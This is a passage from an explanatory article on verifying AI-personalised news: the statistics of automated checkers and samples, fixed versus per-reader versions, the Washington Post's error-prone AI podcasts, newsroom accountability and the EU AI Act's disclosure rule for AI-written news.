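flagged rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of versions, the true rate of inconsistent versions is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Among 1,000 versions, 40 would be inconsistent, and the checker would flag 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the 960 consistent versions, for a total of 80 flags.

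| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong versions | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct versions | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Pastorino and Moosavi corrected their jury's framing labels in a similar way. The correction gives the right total but doesn't show which eight of the versions that passed are wrong, so editors still have to look for them.

The estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 93% instead of 95%, the estimate falls from 4% to 1.4%, and if it is 97%, the estimate rises to 6.5%. Estimating the specificity to within two points takes about 460 versions that people have read and found correct. If the formula gives a negative number, the specificity is probably wrong for these texts, or the sample is too small. Specificity can also differ between subjects. GPT-5.2's false alarm rates on entertainment and hard news differed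 by almost nine points, so a specificity measured on council reports may be wrong for celebrity stories.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because wrong versions are rare. If 4% are wrong, editors have to read about 1,250 versions to find 50 wrong ones. They can plant errors instead, such as changing "six months" to "six weeks", but a planted error may be easier to catch than one a model makes on its own.

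### How many versions to read

Suppose the editors read 300 versions chosen at random and find no errors. If a share *p* of all versions is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The editors can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the versions are wrong, which could still be 10,000 out of a million.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* correct versions is 3/*n*. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 correct versions, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. A single error among 300 versions raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. These figures assume that editors spot every error. If they spot only 80%, the limit after 300 apparently correct versions is about 1.25%.

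An overall sample can hide a problem in one group. If the 300 versions come from 24 languages, each language gets about 12, and even if all 12 Georgian versions are correct, the error rate in Georgian could still be as high as 22%. Media professionals told Yu and colleagues that they used or expected automation in overnight news, weather and minority-language bulletins, often where few people would read the output before it went out, so those services need their own samples.

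The most useful versions to sample are those the checker has passed. In the table above, a sample of 300 of the 920 passed versions would contain two or three wrong ones on average, and those would show what kind of error gets through. If editors also read everything the checker flags, they can estimate its sensitivity from their own stories without planting errors.

### A fixed menu or a new text for each reader

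A publisher can limit how much it has to check by offering a fixed menu, where a model writes a few versions of each article and the publisher checks them before release. An app that offers 112 articles a day in eight versions, as TailorMadeTimes might, would have at most 896 texts to check each day. Alternatively, the model can write a new text for each reader on request. The table compares the two designs, assuming the checker described above, 100,000 readers who each read ten articles a day, and five minutes to check a text.

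| | Fixed menu | New text for each reader |
|---|---|---|
| Texts a day | 896 | 1,000,000 |
| Texts the checker flags | 72 | 80,000 |
| Time to read the flagged texts | 6 hours | 6,667 hours |
| Time to read every text | 75 hours | 83,333 hours |
| Wrong texts the checker passes | 7 | 8,000 |

Ten editors could read the whole menu in a day. That is a lot of people for a local paper, but one editor could read the flagged texts and a sample of the others. Editors can also fix a mistake on the menu for everyone at once, but the mistake reaches everyone who picks that version, while one in a text written for a single reader misleads only that person.

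When each reader gets a new text, nobody can read the flagged ones in time, so the software has to act on the flag. It can block the text and show the source article instead. Editors then spend no time on the 48,000 correct texts that the checker blocks by mistake, and the readers affected only get a less personal article. The publisher can therefore set a stricter cut-off than it could with a menu of versions. But the source article doesn't work well for readers who can't read English or who need simple language. Their fallback should be a general Spanish or plain-English version that an editor has already approved.

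Software can also ask the model to try again after a failure, but each retry is another chance to produce an error that the checker misses. On a confusing story, the model might get half its attempts wrong. If the software retries until a text passes, about 17% of the texts that readers receive will be wrong, because the checker passes a fifth of the wrong attempts. After one or two failures, it is better to show the fallback.

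A publisher can only correct versions it has logged. For each version, the log needs the text the reader saw, the revision of the source, the model, the description of the reader and the checker's verdict. The prompt alone is not enough, since a model may not write the same text twice. When an editor finds an error, the publisher can search the log for other versions with the same claim, replace them and send a correction to the people who received them. Because the log records what each person read and how the system described them, the publisher has to limit who can see it and how long it keeps it.

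### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025, The Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", an audio briefing that adapts to each listener's reading history. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports that one language model turns a Post story into a short script and a second model checks the script for accuracy. Software then joins the pieces, and a synthetic voice reads the result. Listeners can change the mix of topics and the hosts. A note in the app advises them to check the podcast against its source material.

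Within a day or so, Post staff had reported mispronounced names and misattributed or invented quotations. The podcasts also added commentary, sometimes presenting a source's view as the newspaper's own. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed in three rounds of internal tests before the release. The company's review concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, but the product team still recommended a release, with a label saying the tool was unfinished and could make errors.

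The failure rates may include scripts with no factual errors, because the Post had told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and they might also have failed dull or awkward ones. But even if only a quarter of the failed scripts contained a mistake, 17% to 21% of all the scripts would have been wrong. Neither Chappell nor Tani says how many errors the second model caught, and it is unclear whether that model had already checked the scripts that the testers failed.

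Some on the *Washington Post*'s product team saw the errors in its AI-generated podcasts as normal when testing a new feature, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. The Post said the podcasts were a beta version, and TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that it planned to continue. The staff union objected that the paper corrects errors in its articles and asked why a podcast should meet a lower standard. Asking listeners to check a briefing against the source also defeats much of its purpose, since people listen to one to avoid reading the articles.

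Two simple measures might have caught many of these errors. A program can block any script containing a quotation that isn't in the source, though it would need a different rule for translations. If one script for a story serves many listeners, editors could also read each script once before the software assembles the episodes. Much of the product would then be a fixed set of scripts.

The New York Times made a similar mistake without any personalisation. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that the newspaper published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Editors at a large newspaper can evidently miss an invented quotation too, and comparing this one with a transcript would have exposed it.

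### Who answers for a version nobody has read

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals from public, commercial and state-affiliated organisations in Germany, China and Malaysia. One manager pointed out that with "a thousand versions or a thousand users", journalists could not read everything. An editor at a public broadcaster said that no organisation could employ 15,000 people to double-check AI texts.

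Six of the sixteen nevertheless held a human author or editor responsible for AI errors, mostly in answer to hypothetical cases. One described a colleague who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report, and said that journalists "own our stories". The broadcaster's editor held management responsible unless an employee had been careless or ignored the approval procedure. An early-career journalist said their pay and resources limited what they could check, and they could promise only that every sentence had a source.

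Yu and colleagues warn that front-line staff may take the blame for systems they do not control. A person who approves the Marfield report has not approved the shopkeepers' version, and may not know it exists. Yu and colleagues argue that responsibility should also fall on the people who require AI to be used, set it up and decide how much review it gets. By that argument, whoever chooses the checker's cut-off and the sample size would be answerable for the errors those choices let through.

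### The EU's rule on AI-written news

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, publishers must disclose when AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

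The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that interpret the exemption narrowly. In one example, which is very close to the Marfield case, an AI summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council's decision needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. The review has to examine the substance and include fact-checking at a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify. The exemption no longer applies if AI substantively changes a text after an editor has signed it off.

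Approving the source is therefore not enough to exempt the versions, and neither is having a second model check them, as the Post does. Reading a sample of 300 probably does not exempt the versions outside the sample, because nobody has examined them. A publisher with a fixed menu of versions could read every one and qualify. Labrador CMS, which supplies software to news publishers, advertises a system that logs journalists' edits to AI drafts as evidence for the exemption. Such a log can prove that somebody changed the text, but not that they checked its facts.

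The rule covers only published texts, which the guidelines define as accessible to an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential readers. It doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes at a user's request and that only that user can see. The guidelines leave unclear whether the rule covers a version that a newspaper's app writes for one subscriber without being asked. The Commission calls the guidelines a first interpretation and plans to revise them with experience. A publisher can avoid the legal question by labeling such versions anyway, but readers would learn from the label only that AI was involved, not whether the version left out the ambulances.
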